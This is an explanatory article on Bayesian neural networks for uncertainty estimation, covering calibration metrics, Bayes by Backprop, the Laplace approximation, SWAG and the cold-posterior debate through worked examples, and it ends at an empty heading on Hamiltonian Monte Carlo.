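# Bayesian neural networks for uncertainty: Bayes by Backprop, Laplace, SWAG and the dispute over their reliability

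## What does it mean for a neural network to be uncertain about its weights?

A Bayesian neural network has a probability distribution over its weights instead of fixed values. The weights are the adjustable numbers inside the network, often millions of them. Ordinary training searches for one good setting of these numbers and discards others that would have fitted the data about as well. The Bayesian version keeps these alternatives and averages their predictions, weighted by probability. The more the alternatives disagree, the more spread out the averaged prediction is. The idea goes back to the early 1990s, and much of the work since then has gone into approximating the distribution, because nobody can compute it exactly for a network of useful size.

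Modelling uncertainty about weights is meant to address a defect in the confidence of ordinary networks. A classifier produces one score per class, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one. The largest probability is the network's confidence, and nothing in the procedure forces it down on inputs unlike the training data. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved that in ReLU networks, a very common type, confidence approaches 100% as almost any input is scaled up. A ReLU network is built from the function max(0, z), and it divides the input space into finitely many regions and computes a linear function plus a constant in each. The scaled input eventually enters one region and stays there. From then on, the gap between the top score and the others grows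 in proportion to the scaling, and softmax turns that growing gap into higher confidence. Dividing all the scores by a constant delays this but doesn't prevent it.

The theorem applies to inputs that can grow without limit, but the pixel values in an image are bounded, so Hein and colleagues also measured confidence on real pictures. They trained a network on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of ten kinds of animals and vehicles. Its average confidence was 0.949 on new photographs of the same kinds and still 0.800 on photographs of house numbers, for which none of its ten answers could be right. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) proves that a network can also avoid the runaway confidence without averaging over weights, if it has one suitably built extra class. The network can assign unfamiliar inputs to that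 class, but it still does not represent uncertainty about its weights.

### From one setting to a distribution

Write $w$ for the whole list of weights, $D$ for the training data, $x$ for an input and $y$ for its label. The prior $p(w)$ is the distribution over weights assumed before seeing data, usually a Gaussian centred on zero. The likelihood $p(D|w)$ is the probability that a network with weights $w$ assigns to the observed labels. Bayes' rule combines them into the posterior, the distribution over weights after seeing the data:

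$$p(w|D) = \frac{p(D|w)\,p(w)}{p(D)}, \qquad p(D) = \int p(D|w)\,p(w)\,dw.$$

Ordinary training already uses most of this. The single weight setting with the highest posterior density is the MAP estimate (for "maximum a posteriori"), and finding it means maximising $\log p(D|w) + \log p(w)$. With its sign flipped, the first term is the usual training loss: cross-entropy for classification, squared error for regression with Gaussian noise. For a Gaussian prior with variance $s^2$ on every weight, the second term is $-\|w\|^2/(2s^2)$ plus a constant. So the quantity to minimise is

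$$-\log p(D|w) + \frac{\|w\|^2}{2s^2}.$$

The added penalty on large weights is called weight decay. Training with it is mathematically equivalent to assuming a Gaussian prior and keeping only the peak of the posterior. A narrower prior means a stronger penalty. *Weight Uncertainty in Neural Networks* (Blundell, Cornebise and colleagues, 2015) starts from this correspondence.

For Wilson (2019), in *The Case for Bayesian Deep Learning*, keeping only the peak is the step that matters. MAP estimation has a prior and a posterior in it and is still "not at all Bayesian", because it bets everything on one hypothesis. The alternative is Bayesian model averaging, which predicts with every weight setting in proportion to its posterior probability:

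$$p(y|x,D) = \int p(y|x,w)\,p(w|D)\,dw \;\approx\; \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M} p(y|x,w_i), \qquad w_i \sim p(w|D).$$

In practice, people estimate the integral with the right-hand side. They draw $M$ weight settings from the posterior, or from something close to it, and average the probabilities that these settings predict. Averaging in this way means assuming that one setting is right but can't yet be identified from the data, not that the truth is a blend of many networks.

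An ordinary network is the special case in which all the posterior probability is placed on a single setting of the weights, the MAP estimate. Wilson and Izmailov (2020), in *Bayesian Deep Learning and a Probabilistic Perspective of Generalization*, point out that this does almost no harm if the posterior is narrow and predictions barely change across it. They argue that the opposite is true of modern networks, because the data leave open a great many settings that make different predictions on new inputs.

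Disagreement among weight settings is epistemic uncertainty, which comes from limited data about which model is right. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from noise in the labels themselves, as when two careful people would label a blurred photograph differently. Kendall and Gal (2017) explain in *What Uncertainties Do We Need in Bayesian Deep Learning for Computer Vision?* that enough data would remove epistemic uncertainty but not aleatoric uncertainty. An ordinary network can learn to estimate the noise, and in regression it needs only a second output for the variance. But Gustafsson, Danelljan and Schön (2019) note in *Evaluating Scalable Bayesian Deep Learning Methods for Robust Computer Vision* that such a network still has no estimate of the uncertainty in its own weights.

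### Two weights and one observation

A model with two weights is small enough to do all of this exactly. Let

$$y = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + \text{noise},$$

where the noise is Gaussian with variance 1. The prior is $N(0, I)$, so each weight has mean 0 and variance 1, independently of the other. There is a single observation: $x = (1,1)$ and $y = 3$.

Because the output is linear in the weights and everything is Gaussian, the posterior is Gaussian too. The easiest route to it is the precision matrix $\Lambda$, the inverse of the covariance matrix $\Sigma$, since precisions simply add. The prior contributes $I$, and the observation contributes $xx^\top$ divided by the noise variance:

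$$\Lambda = I + xx^\top = \begin{pmatrix}2&1\\1&2\end{pmatrix}, \qquad \Sigma = \Lambda^{-1} = \frac13\begin{pmatrix}2&-1\\-1&2\end{pmatrix}, \qquad \mu = \Sigma\,x\,y = \begin{pmatrix}1\\1\end{pmatrix}.$$

The posterior mean $\mu = (1,1)$ is also the MAP estimate, since a Gaussian peaks at its mean. It predicts 2 at the training input, where the observed value was 3, because the prior acts as weight decay and pulls the weights toward zero. Under the prior, $w_1+w_2$ has mean 0 and variance 2. The observation puts it at 3 with variance 1, and the precision-weighted average of the two is 2.

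The observation reduces the variance of the sum $w_1+w_2$ from 2 under the prior to $\frac23+\frac23-\frac23=\frac23$ under the posterior. The variance of the difference $w_1-w_2$ stays at $\frac23+\frac23+\frac23=2$, because the output at $x=(1,1)$ depends only on the sum and so gives no information about the difference. The negative entries in $\Sigma$ mean that if $w_1$ is larger than 1, $w_2$ is probably smaller than 1.

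The weight settings $(2,0)$ and $(2,2)$ lie equally far from the peak, but their posterior densities differ. At $(2,0)$ the weights still sum to 2, and the density is $e^{-1}\approx 0.37$ of the maximum. At $(2,2)$ they sum to 4, and the density is only $e^{-3}\approx 0.05$ of the maximum. So $(2,0)$, $(1,1)$ and $(0,2)$ are all plausible settings. They all predict 2 at the input $(1,1)$, but at $(1,-1)$ they predict 2, 0 and −2 respectively.

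Averaging over the whole posterior turns that disagreement into a number:

| Input | Mean prediction | Variance from the weights (epistemic) | Variance from noise (aleatoric) | Total variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 2 | 2/3 | 1 | 5/3 |
| (1, −1) | 0 | 2 | 1 | 3 |

The MAP estimate alone gives the same two means, but with a variance of 1 in both rows, so it cannot distinguish the input it trained on from one it has learned nothing about. The gap widens further out. At $(10,-10)$, for example, the variance from the weights is 200.

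More data reduces the uncertainty of a prediction only if the data is informative about that prediction. After 100 measurements at $(1,1)$, the variance of the sum falls to $2/201$, about 0.01, and the total variance at $(1,1)$ is almost down to the noise level of 1. The total variance at $(1,-1)$ is still 3. A single measurement there would have cut the variance of the difference from 2 to 2/3.

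### Checking stated confidence against outcomes

The correct posterior is known in the example, but nobody knows how uncertain a real network should be on a given input. Researchers instead compare the network's confidence with how often it is right, and call it calibrated if the two match. A network that gives 100 answers at 90% confidence and gets 80 of them right is overconfident by ten percentage points.

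The usual summary is the expected calibration error (ECE). It sorts $n$ predictions into groups $B_1,\dots,B_M$ of similar confidence, takes the gap between average accuracy and average confidence in each, and weights each gap by the size of its group:

$$\mathrm{ECE}=\sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(B_m)-\mathrm{conf}(B_m)\bigr|.$$

The 100 answers above have an ECE of 0.10. If we add another 100 answers at 60% confidence, and 60 of them are right, the ECE over all 200 is 0.05.

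Accuracy can improve while calibration gets worse. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) compared an old five-layer network with a 110-layer one on CIFAR-100, a set of photographs in 100 classes. The old network's average confidence closely matched its accuracy. The deep network was more accurate, but its confidence was well above its accuracy.

Calibration is of little use without accuracy. A classifier that ignores its input and always outputs the overall class frequencies has an ECE of zero, as *JUCAL* (2026) points out, but it cannot tell one case from another. ECE is also hard to estimate. *A Novel Framework for Uncertainty Quantification via Proper Scores for Classification* (2025) shows that small samples push the estimate up. For example, a perfectly calibrated classifier that gives only ten answers, all at 80% confidence, will show an ECE of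 about 0.10 on average by chance.

The negative log-likelihood (NLL) avoids the trick with class frequencies. For each example it takes minus the logarithm of the probability given to the true label, so a confident mistake is expensive. It is what statisticians call a proper scoring rule: in expectation, only the true probabilities achieve the best score. Here are four forecasters answering 100 yes/no questions, half of which have the answer "yes" (natural logarithms, average per question):

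| Stated confidence | Answers right | ECE | NLL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 80 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 90% | 80 | 0.10 | 0.54 |
| 99% | 80 | 0.19 | 0.93 |
| 50% | 50 | 0 | 0.69 |

The first three rows have the same accuracy, and the coin-flipper in the last row has as good an ECE as the best forecaster. The best forecaster has the best NLL. The 99% forecaster has a worse NLL than the coin-flipper, which is reasonable because 20 mistakes at 99% confidence are a serious failure if someone is acting on the answers.

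All these scores depend on the test inputs. *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles* (Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell, 2016) therefore treats behaviour under distribution shift, where the test data differ from the training data, as a separate question. A network can score well on familiar inputs and still be confidently wrong about unfamiliar ones, such as house numbers.

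### Why nobody computes the integral exactly

The two-weight posterior took only three lines to derive because the output was linear in the weights. In a network, the weights pass through nonlinear layers, and there is no known formula for the integral of $p(D|w)\,p(w)$. Integrating numerically over a grid is also impractical, because a grid with ten values per weight needs 100 evaluations for two weights and $10^{1{,}000{,}000}$ for a million. Wilson's example of a modern network has 30 million weights.

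The shape of the posterior adds to the difficulty. The example has one peak, while a large network has many basins, which are connected regions of weights with low training loss. Some basins are duplicates, because swapping two hidden units along with their connections gives a different point in weight space but the same function. Others contain networks that fit the training data equally well but make different predictions on other inputs, so an average that misses them will understate the uncertainty. The basins are not completely isolated, though, since researchers have found low-loss paths between separately trained solutions.

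Sampling avoids part of the difficulty. As *Bayesian Neural Networks* (2021) explains, Markov chain methods, which move step by step from one weight setting to the next, need the posterior only up to a constant factor, so $p(D)$ drops out. The reference method is Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC), which moves through weight space like a particle sliding over a surface shaped by the posterior, using gradients to travel far between samples. As the run grows longer, the distribution of its samples converges to the true posterior. HMC requires an extreme amount of computation. For *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?* (2021), Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues used 512 of Google's TPU chips, and they report that one sample can take tens of thousands of passes through the training data.

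Deep ensembles require far less computation. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues train the same network several times, five by default, from different random starts and average the predicted probabilities. The runs tend to end in different basins of the loss, so their disagreement gives a usable measure of uncertainty, although researchers dispute whether the method is Bayesian.

The main strategies for approximating the posterior are older than deep learning. In 1992 David MacKay applied Bayesian methods to small networks using the Laplace approximation, which fits a Gaussian around the trained weights. In 1993 Geoffrey Hinton and Drew van Camp proposed choosing a simple family of distributions and adjusting it towards the posterior. They reasoned in terms of description length, since weights specified only roughly take fewer bits to write down. Radford Neal's 1996 work, the classic study of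 HMC for neural networks, also showed that certain Bayesian networks become Gaussian processes, a standard statistical model of random functions, as the number of hidden units goes to infinity. Blundell and colleagues' Bayes by Backprop builds on Hinton and van Camp's proposal. SWAG, from 2019, fits a Gaussian to the path that ordinary training follows through weight space.

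## How do Bayes by Backprop, Laplace and SWAG approximate the posterior?

All three methods approximate the posterior with a Gaussian over the weights. Bayes by Backprop learns a mean and a width for every weight during training. The Laplace approximation takes the width from the curvature of the loss around an already trained network. SWAG takes the width from how much the weights vary when training continues at a high learning rate. A Gaussian has only one peak, so each method covers at most one basin of the loss. The posterior in the two-weight example is Gaussian, so any error there comes from the method rather than from the choice of a Gaussian.

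### Bayes by Backprop

Bayes by Backprop is a form of variational inference, which means choosing a simple family of distributions $q(w)$ and adjusting its parameters until $q$ is as close as possible to the posterior. Blundell and colleagues use a mean-field Gaussian, which treats every weight as independent of the others. They measure closeness with the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, $\mathrm{KL}[q\|p] = \mathbb{E}_q[\log q(w) - \log p(w)]$, which is zero only when the two distributions are the same. The posterior contains the unknown $p(D)$, but that is a constant, so minimising the divergence from $q$ to the posterior is the same as minimising

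$$\mathcal{F} = \mathrm{KL}\bigl[q(w)\,\|\,p(w)\bigr] - \mathbb{E}_{q}\bigl[\log p(D|w)\bigr].$$

The first term grows as $q$ moves away from the prior, and keeps the widths from collapsing to zero. The second term is the usual training loss, averaged over weights drawn from $q$.

The difficulty is that backpropagation, the standard way of computing gradients in a network, cannot differentiate through a random draw. Blundell and colleagues therefore move the randomness outside. Each weight has a mean $\mu$ and a number $\rho$ that sets its standard deviation, and a training step draws standard Gaussian noise $\varepsilon$ and computes

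$$w = \mu + \log(1+\exp(\rho))\cdot\varepsilon .$$

The standard deviation $\sigma=\log(1+\exp(\rho))$ is positive for any $\rho$. Once $\varepsilon$ is fixed, $w$ is a differentiable function of $\mu$ and $\rho$. The network runs with these weights, and backpropagation gives the gradient with respect to $w$, from which the gradients for $\mu$ and $\rho$ are simple to compute. Each training step samples a new $\varepsilon$.

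In the two-weight example, training settles at a standard deviation of about 0.71 for each weight. Suppose both weights have reached that value and both means are 1. The draw $\varepsilon=(1,1)$ gives weights of about $(1.71, 1.71)$, which fit badly, so the gradient pushes both standard deviations down. The draw $(1,-1)$ gives about $(1.71, 0.29)$. These weights still sum to 2 and fit as well as the means do, so the gradient pushes both standard deviations up by the same amount. The two draws are equally likely under $q$, so these changes cancel on average and the standard deviations stay at about 0.71.

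That balance is a variance of $1/2$ per weight, where the exact posterior has $2/3$. The mean-field Gaussian is too wide in one direction and too narrow in the other, and more data makes the mismatch far worse:

| | Variance of $w_1+w_2$ | Variance of $w_1-w_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| Exact posterior, 1 measurement at (1, 1) | 2/3 | 2 |
| Mean-field, 1 measurement | 1 | 1 |
| Exact posterior, 100 measurements at (1, 1) | 0.01 | 2 |
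| Mean-field, 100 measurements | 0.02 | 0.02 |

With independent weights of equal variance, the uncertainty of a prediction depends only on the length of the input, not on its direction. The mean-field model therefore gives the same uncertainty at $(1,1)$ and $(1,-1)$, although it has data for only one of them. After 100 measurements, it assigns almost no uncertainty to the difference between the two weights, which none of the measurements tested. The model errs towards overconfidence because the KL divergence penalises $q$ heavily for putting probability where the posterior has almost none, but only lightly for leaving out regions where the posterior has a lot. Blundell and colleagues acknowledged that variational methods tend to underestimate uncertainty, but said that this had caused no trouble in their experiments.

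Bayes by Backprop doubles the number of parameters, and each training step took about twice as long as one with dropout, which randomly switches off units during training. When training on small batches, Blundell and colleagues divide the KL term among the batches. Their preferred scheme puts most of the term on the first few batches of each pass through the data, but the shares add up to the full term. Later variational work often shrinks the whole term.

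Their main test in 2015 was MNIST, a set of handwritten digits with 10,000 test images. These are the error rates of networks with two hidden layers of 1,200 units:

| Method | Test error |
|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 1.88% |
| Dropout | 1.36% |
| Bayes by Backprop, Gaussian prior | 2.04% |
| Bayes by Backprop, scale-mixture prior | 1.32% |

The scale-mixture prior combines a wide Gaussian with a very narrow one, so most weights are likely to be close to zero and a few to be large. The choice of prior affected the error much more than the choice between Bayes by Backprop and dropout, whose results differed by four images. With the plain Gaussian prior, Bayes by Backprop did worse than ordinary training. Its error was 1.82% with 400 units per layer and rose as the network grew.

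The evidence on uncertainty, which error rates don't measure, came from two experiments. In a one-dimensional regression, the predicted range widened away from the data. In a simulated game of deciding which mushrooms to eat, the program drew new weights before each decision, so uncertain weights led it to try different actions. It began exploring at once, while a program that always took the action it rated best ate nothing for about 1,000 steps.

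### The Laplace approximation

Laplace leaves training alone. Daxberger, Kristiadi and colleagues (2021), in *Laplace Redux*, describe it as an add-on that works even for a network downloaded from the internet. Write $L(w) = -\log p(D|w) - \log p(w)$ for the training loss with weight decay, and $w^*$ for the MAP estimate, where training ends. The slope of $L$ is zero there, so a second-order expansion has only two terms:

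$$L(w) \approx L(w^*) + \tfrac12 (w-w^*)^\top H\,(w-w^*).$$

$H$ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss. The posterior is proportional to $e^{-L(w)}$, and the exponential of a negative quadratic is a Gaussian, so the approximation is $N(w^*, H^{-1})$. The variance is small in directions where the loss curves steeply, because a small change in the weights worsens the fit considerably, and large in directions where the loss is flat.

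In the example, $L(w) = \frac12(3-w_1-w_2)^2 + \frac12(w_1^2+w_2^2)$ up to a constant. This is quadratic, so the expansion is exact. The second derivatives of $L$ are the entries of $\Lambda$, and full Laplace gives the exact posterior.

For a real network the trouble is the size of $H$. With 30 million weights it has $9\times10^{14}$ entries. It can also have negative eigenvalues if training has not reached a true minimum, and then no Gaussian has $H^{-1}$ as its covariance. The usual remedy for the negative eigenvalues is the generalised Gauss-Newton matrix:

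$$G = \sum_n J(x_n)^\top A_n\,J(x_n).$$

$J(x_n)$ contains the derivatives of the network's outputs with respect to its weights, and $A_n$ is the curvature of the loss with respect to those outputs. Compared with the Hessian of the data term, $G$ omits everything that involves second derivatives of the network itself. It never has negative eigenvalues, so adding the prior's precision gives a matrix with an inverse. $G$ is still as large as $H$, however, and there are several ways to shrink it:

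- Diagonal Laplace keeps one curvature per weight and ignores the rest. In the example it keeps the two 2s on the diagonal of $\Lambda$ and gives each weight variance $1/2$, exactly the mean-field error.
- Kronecker-factored Laplace ignores correlations between layers. Within a layer it approximates the curvature by a product of two small matrices, one computed from the layer's inputs and one from the gradients at its outputs. A layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs has a million weights, so its full block would have $10^{12}$ entries. The two factors have a million each.
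- Last-layer Laplace fixes every layer except the final one and applies the method to that. It is the default in Daxberger and colleagues' software library. The cost is low, but the features computed by the earlier layers count as certain.

The shortcuts achieve these savings by ignoring the correlations that matter in the two-weight example. Rodemann, Marquard and colleagues (2026) write in *Self-Supervised Laplace Approximation for Bayesian Uncertainty Quantification* that the Hessian remains a bottleneck to some degree even with these shortcuts.

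Laplace also gives an estimate of $p(D)$, the probability of the data averaged over the prior. Comparing this estimate across prior variances makes it possible to choose a variance without a validation set. Daxberger and colleagues recommend tuning the variance because the results depend on it. In 2021 they found that, overall, Laplace performed competitively with more popular methods while requiring much less computation.

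### Why sampling from Laplace can go wrong

The obvious way to predict with the Laplace Gaussian is to draw weights from it, run the network with each draw and average. This often works badly: the averaged network no longer fits its own training data. The linear example cannot show the problem, but a network with two weights and one nonlinearity can. Roy, Miani and colleagues (2024), in *Reparameterization invariance in approximate Bayesian inference*, use

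$$f(x) = w_1\max(0, w_2x).$$

Doubling $w_2$ and halving $w_1$ leaves this function unchanged, so the weight settings that fit a given dataset equally well lie along a curve.

Suppose there are 100 measurements at $x=1$ with an average of 1, and the noise and the prior are as before. The MAP estimate has both weights at about 0.995 and predicts 0.99. The data constrain the weights tightly across the curve, where the Gauss-Newton matrix gives a variance of $1/199$. At the MAP estimate, the data have no effect along the curve, so the variance in that direction is the prior's, 1. But the Gaussian spreads along a straight line, and the curve bends away from it. Two standard deviations along that line, the weights are about $(-0.42, 2.41)$, and the network predicts −1.01 at $x=1$, where the measurements average 1. The average prediction over all draws is about 0.56.

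Immer, Korzepa and Bauer (2020), in *Improving predictions of Bayesian neural nets via local linearization*, trace the failure to an inconsistency. The Gauss-Newton matrix would be the exact curvature if the network were linear in its weights, so using it amounts to finding the posterior of a linearised network. Predictions should then come from the same linearised network:

$$f_{\text{lin}}(x,w) = f(x,w^*) + J(x)(w-w^*).$$

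In the small network above, the draw $(-0.42, 2.41)$ now gives a prediction of 0.99, because the linearised function does not change along the straight line on which the draw moved. Regression does not require drawing weights, because the prediction is Gaussian, with mean $f(x,w^*)$ and variance $J(x)\,\Sigma\,J(x)^\top$ plus the noise variance, where $\Sigma$ is now the Laplace covariance. Classification needs one more approximation to handle the softmax.

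Immer and colleagues tested the idea on a classifier with two parameters, small enough to compare with 100,000 HMC samples. The true posterior was skewed, so the symmetric Laplace Gaussian put probability on regions where the posterior had almost none. Weights from those regions gave wildly wrong predictions. The linearised predictions, using the same Gaussian, closely resembled those from HMC.

Roy and colleagues give a geometric explanation for why linearising the network, a second approximation, reduces the errors caused by the first, the Gaussian. A network with more weights than data has many directions in weight space in which very small steps leave its outputs on the training data unchanged. The data cannot narrow the Gaussian in these directions, so it keeps the full width of the prior there. In the linearised network, steps of any size in these directions leave the training predictions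 unchanged. In the original network, the weights that give the same training predictions form a curved set, so a large straight step leaves the set and changes those predictions. If this explanation is right, the errors should shrink as the number of unconstrained directions falls, and they did when Roy and colleagues added training data while keeping the network the same size. They also proposed an alternative that keeps the original network. It takes many small random steps and recomputes the curvature after each, so that the path can follow the curved set. Linearised Laplace corresponds to taking a single step.

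In *laplax Laplace Approximations with JAX*, Weber, Mucsányi and colleagues (2025) fitted a small network to noisy samples of a sine wave and compared linearised with sampled predictions. With full curvature and hyperparameters tuned for NLL, the linearised predictions had an NLL of 0.51 and the sampled ones 3.44. With last-layer Laplace the values were close, at 0.45 and 0.54, as expected when the output is already linear in the uncertain weights. With a diagonal covariance both did badly, at 2.58 and 2.50, since a diagonal covariance discards the correlations between weights and linearising the network cannot restore them.

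### SWAG

SWAG stands for SWA-Gaussian, after stochastic weight averaging (SWA), an earlier technique that averages the weights a network passes through late in training. Maddox, Garipov and colleagues (2019), in *A Simple Baseline for Bayesian Uncertainty in Deep Learning*, added a covariance to that average. The algorithm is short:

1. Start from a trained network and continue with stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which follows gradients computed on small random batches of data. Keep the learning rate constant and high, so that the weights keep moving instead of settling.
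2. About once per pass through the data, update a running average of the weights and a running average of their squares. These give the mean $\bar w$ and a variance for each weight, $\Sigma_{\text{diag}}$.
3. Store the last $K$ deviations of the weights from their running average as the columns of a matrix $\hat D$.

To predict, draw two independent vectors of standard Gaussian noise, $z_1$ with one entry per weight and $z_2$ with $K$ entries, and set

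$$w = \bar w + \frac{1}{\sqrt2}\,\Sigma_{\text{diag}}^{1/2}z_1 + \frac{1}{\sqrt{2(K-1)}}\,\hat D z_2 .$$

The $z_1$ term varies each weight separately, and the $z_2$ term moves all the weights together along directions that SGD travelled. Both terms include the variance of the weights, so the covariance of each is halved. The method stores $K+2$ vectors with one entry per weight, which for $K=20$ and 30 million weights is 660 million numbers. Training takes hardly more computation than usual, but prediction takes much more. Maddox and colleagues averaged 30 draws in most experiments, and networks with batch normalisation, which rescales activations using statistics of the data, need those statistics recomputed for every draw.

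The path of SGD can carry information about the posterior because noise from the random batches keeps pushing the weights away from the minimum, and the slope of the loss pulls them back. The pull is weaker in flat directions, so the weights wander further. If the loss is quadratic and the noise is equally strong in every direction, the spread of the weights has the same shape as the Laplace Gaussian. But its size also depends on the learning rate, which has no effect on the posterior. Doubling a small learning rate roughly doubles the variance.

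The two-weight example has a single data point, so every batch is the whole dataset and SGD has no noise. It never moves if it starts at the MAP estimate $(1,1)$. If it starts elsewhere with a learning rate below $2/3$, it converges to $(1,1)$ and SWAG's covariance shrinks towards zero. SWAG would then report no uncertainty about $w_1-w_2$, whose true variance is 2.

Noise alone does not solve this. With 100 noisy measurements at $(1,1)$, the differences between random batches move only the sum of the weights. SWAG still assigns some variance to the difference between the weights, which comes from $\Sigma_{\text{diag}}$ because it ignores their correlation. That variance is a third of the variance of the sum, but in the exact posterior it is 201 times the variance of the sum. Large networks differ in many ways from this example, but Maddox and colleagues expected a similar problem there.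 SGD explores a small part of weight space, and they warned that SWAG probably underestimates the variance in most other directions.

Maddox and colleagues also tested Mandt, Hoffman and Blei's 2017 theory linking SGD to the posterior and found that its assumptions fail for deep networks. The theory assumes that the loss curves upwards in every direction around the minimum, but in a trained 164-layer network, PreResNet-164, the Hessian of the training loss had an eigenvalue of −272. The learning rate that should make the spread of SGD match the posterior was also about ten times too large to use, so in practice people choose the learning rate using validation data. The case for SWAG is empirical. Among the main directions of SWAG's covariance, Maddox and colleagues found that the loss was flatter in those where SWAG assigned more variance.

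Their comparison with deep ensembles used the same network on CIFAR-100:

| Method | Training runs | NLL |
|---|---|---|
| Three ordinary networks, averaged | 3 | 0.6922 |
| One SWAG model | 1 | 0.6595 |
| Five ordinary networks, averaged | 5 | 0.6478 |

One SWAG run thus outperformed an ensemble of three ordinary networks and came close to an ensemble of five. SWAG requires less computation only during training, because each prediction with 30 draws takes 30 runs of the network, compared with five for the larger ensemble.

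### The three methods compared

None of the three Gaussians covers other basins. The table lists what else each method misses.

| Method | When it is applied | What it stores | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayes by Backprop | During training | A mean and a width for each weight | All correlations between weights |
| Laplace | After training | The trained weights and a curvature matrix: full, diagonal, two factors per layer, or last layer only | The posterior's shape away from the peak, plus whatever the smaller matrix leaves out |
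| SWAG | In extra or final epochs of training | $K+2$ vectors the size of the network | Directions that SGD does not explore; the overall width depends on the learning rate |

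## Would the exact posterior predict well if we could compute it?

The closest approximation so far to an exact posterior for a sizeable network, from 2021, predicted better than a single trained network on familiar inputs but no better on corrupted ones. In *How Good is the Bayes Posterior in Deep Neural Networks Really?*, Wenzel, Roth and colleagues (2020) had found that averaging over the posterior did worse than ordinary training, and asked what use a more accurate approximation would then be. Predictions improved when they made the posterior artificially narrow, which they called the cold posterior effect.

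They narrowed the posterior by raising it to the power $1/T$, where $T$ is the temperature. Setting $T=1$ leaves the Bayes posterior unchanged. Lower values concentrate the probability around the peak, and at $T=0$ only the MAP estimate remains. If the prior and likelihood correctly describe how the data arose, $T=1$ gives the best predictions on average. Better predictions at lower temperatures therefore point to a fault in the prior, the likelihood or the sampling.

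### The evidence for cold posteriors

Wenzel and colleagues tested ResNet-20, a 20-layer image network, on CIFAR-10, and a CNN-LSTM text network on classifying IMDB film reviews as positive or negative. Their sampler works like SGD with momentum, but adds Gaussian noise with variance proportional to $T$ at every step. If the steps are small enough, the weights it visits are approximately draws from the posterior at temperature $T$.

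At $T=1$ the averaged ResNet classified 88.2% of the test images correctly, compared with 92.2% for a single network trained with SGD. Accuracy and NLL were much better below $T=1/10$, and even at $T=0.0001$ the averaged ResNet still beat the single network. On IMDB the best temperatures were between about 0.01 and 0.2. Calibration also improved at low temperatures.

They first suspected the sampler. In an accurate simulation the momentum has a known distribution, so they checked how often its kinetic energy fell inside the range that should contain it 99% of the time. The rate was 98.9% on CIFAR-10 and 95.4% on IMDB. Changing the batch size did not move the best temperature to 1, and extrapolating to infinitely many samples did not make $T=1$ competitive. The sampler also agreed closely with HMC, the computationally intensive reference method, but that test used networks with ten hidden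 units per layer and 100 artificial data points, so it is weak evidence about a ResNet.

The likelihood was harder to rule out. The ResNet used data augmentation, which randomly flips and shifts the training images, and batch normalisation, which makes the output for one image depend on others in the batch. Neither fits the formula for a likelihood. Without them, accuracy was 87.8% at $T\approx0.02$ and 87.1% at $T=1$, and the NLL was 0.39 at both. Wenzel and colleagues called this slightly inconclusive and relied on their IMDB experiment, where the model had used neither technique.

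They found a problem with the prior. A network with weights drawn from $N(0,I)$ tended to assign nearly all CIFAR-10 images to the same few classes. Changing the prior variance did not remove the effect, and larger networks showed it more strongly. They concluded that the prior was probably involved but might not be the only cause.

Earlier papers had already used cold posteriors. Wenzel and colleagues list four sampling papers with temperatures of 1/5 or lower, and in two of them coding mistakes had lowered the temperature. In variational inference, researchers had multiplied the KL term, which keeps the approximation near the prior, by factors between 1/2 and 0.00001. Wenzel and colleagues knew of no published work in Bayesian deep learning that performed well at $T=1$.

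### Two meanings of temperature

Lowering the weight of the KL term is not quite the same as cooling the posterior. It sharpens the likelihood and leaves the prior alone, whereas Wenzel and colleagues sharpened both in their experiments. The difference matters most where the data are silent, as in the two-weight example at $T=0.1$:

| | Mean prediction at (1, 1) | Variance of $w_1+w_2$ | Variance of $w_1-w_2$ |
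|---|---|---|---|
| Bayes' rule, $T=1$ | 2 | 0.67 | 2 |
| Whole posterior cooled | 2 | 0.067 | 0.2 |
| Only the likelihood sharpened | 2.86 | 0.095 | 2 |

Cooling the whole posterior divides every variance by ten, including that of $w_1-w_2$, about which the single observation gives no information. Sharpening only the likelihood has the same effect as repeating the observation ten times. The mean moves towards the observed value of 3, and the variance of $w_1-w_2$ stays at 2. With a Gaussian prior, cooling the whole posterior is equivalent to sharpening the likelihood and multiplying the prior variance by $T$. So if cooling improves predictions, the likelihood may be too weak, the prior may be too wide, or both.

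### Is T = 1 special?

Wilson and Izmailov replied that we should not expect $T=1$ to be best. Bayes' rule is optimal only for a correct model, one in which some setting of the weights and noise describes exactly how the data arose. Every model is misspecified in this sense, off-the-shelf neural networks especially so. In their view, choosing a temperature on validation data expresses the belief that the model is wrong. To the objection that cooling counts the data several times, they answered that Bayesians already accept using the data to choose the prior variance, as Laplace methods do.

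This explains why the best temperature might differ from 1, but not why it would be so far below 1. Much of the statistical work on misspecified models recommends temperatures above 1, to stop the posterior from narrowing too fast. Wilson and Izmailov acknowledge that theoretical results are easier to obtain for temperatures above 1, but they cite work in which lower temperatures also help.

They also argued that a tempered posterior is the ordinary posterior of a model with a different likelihood, $p(y|x,w)^{1/T}$. Wenzel and colleagues objected that these powers no longer add up to one over the possible labels, and that the factor needed to normalise them depends on the weights. Suppose one weight setting gives the true label of a yes/no question probability 0.8 and another gives it 0.5. At $T=1/2$ these probabilities are squared to 0.64 and 0.25, so tempering favours the first setting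 by a factor of 2.56. Rescaling each setting's squared probabilities to add up to one over both labels gives the true label 0.94 and 0.5, a factor of 1.88, so the tempered posterior differs from the posterior under the normalised likelihood.

The objection holds for classification, which the experiments tested. Wilson and Izmailov are right about regression with fixed Gaussian noise, where the correction is the same for all weights. In the two-weight example, sharpening the likelihood at $T=0.1$ gives the same posterior as assuming a noise variance of 0.1. They add that the predictions still differ, because the new likelihood also applies to future labels. At $(1,1)$ the total variance would be about 1.10 with the original noise and 0.20 with the new noise.

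### Hamiltonian Monte Carlo on full-size networks

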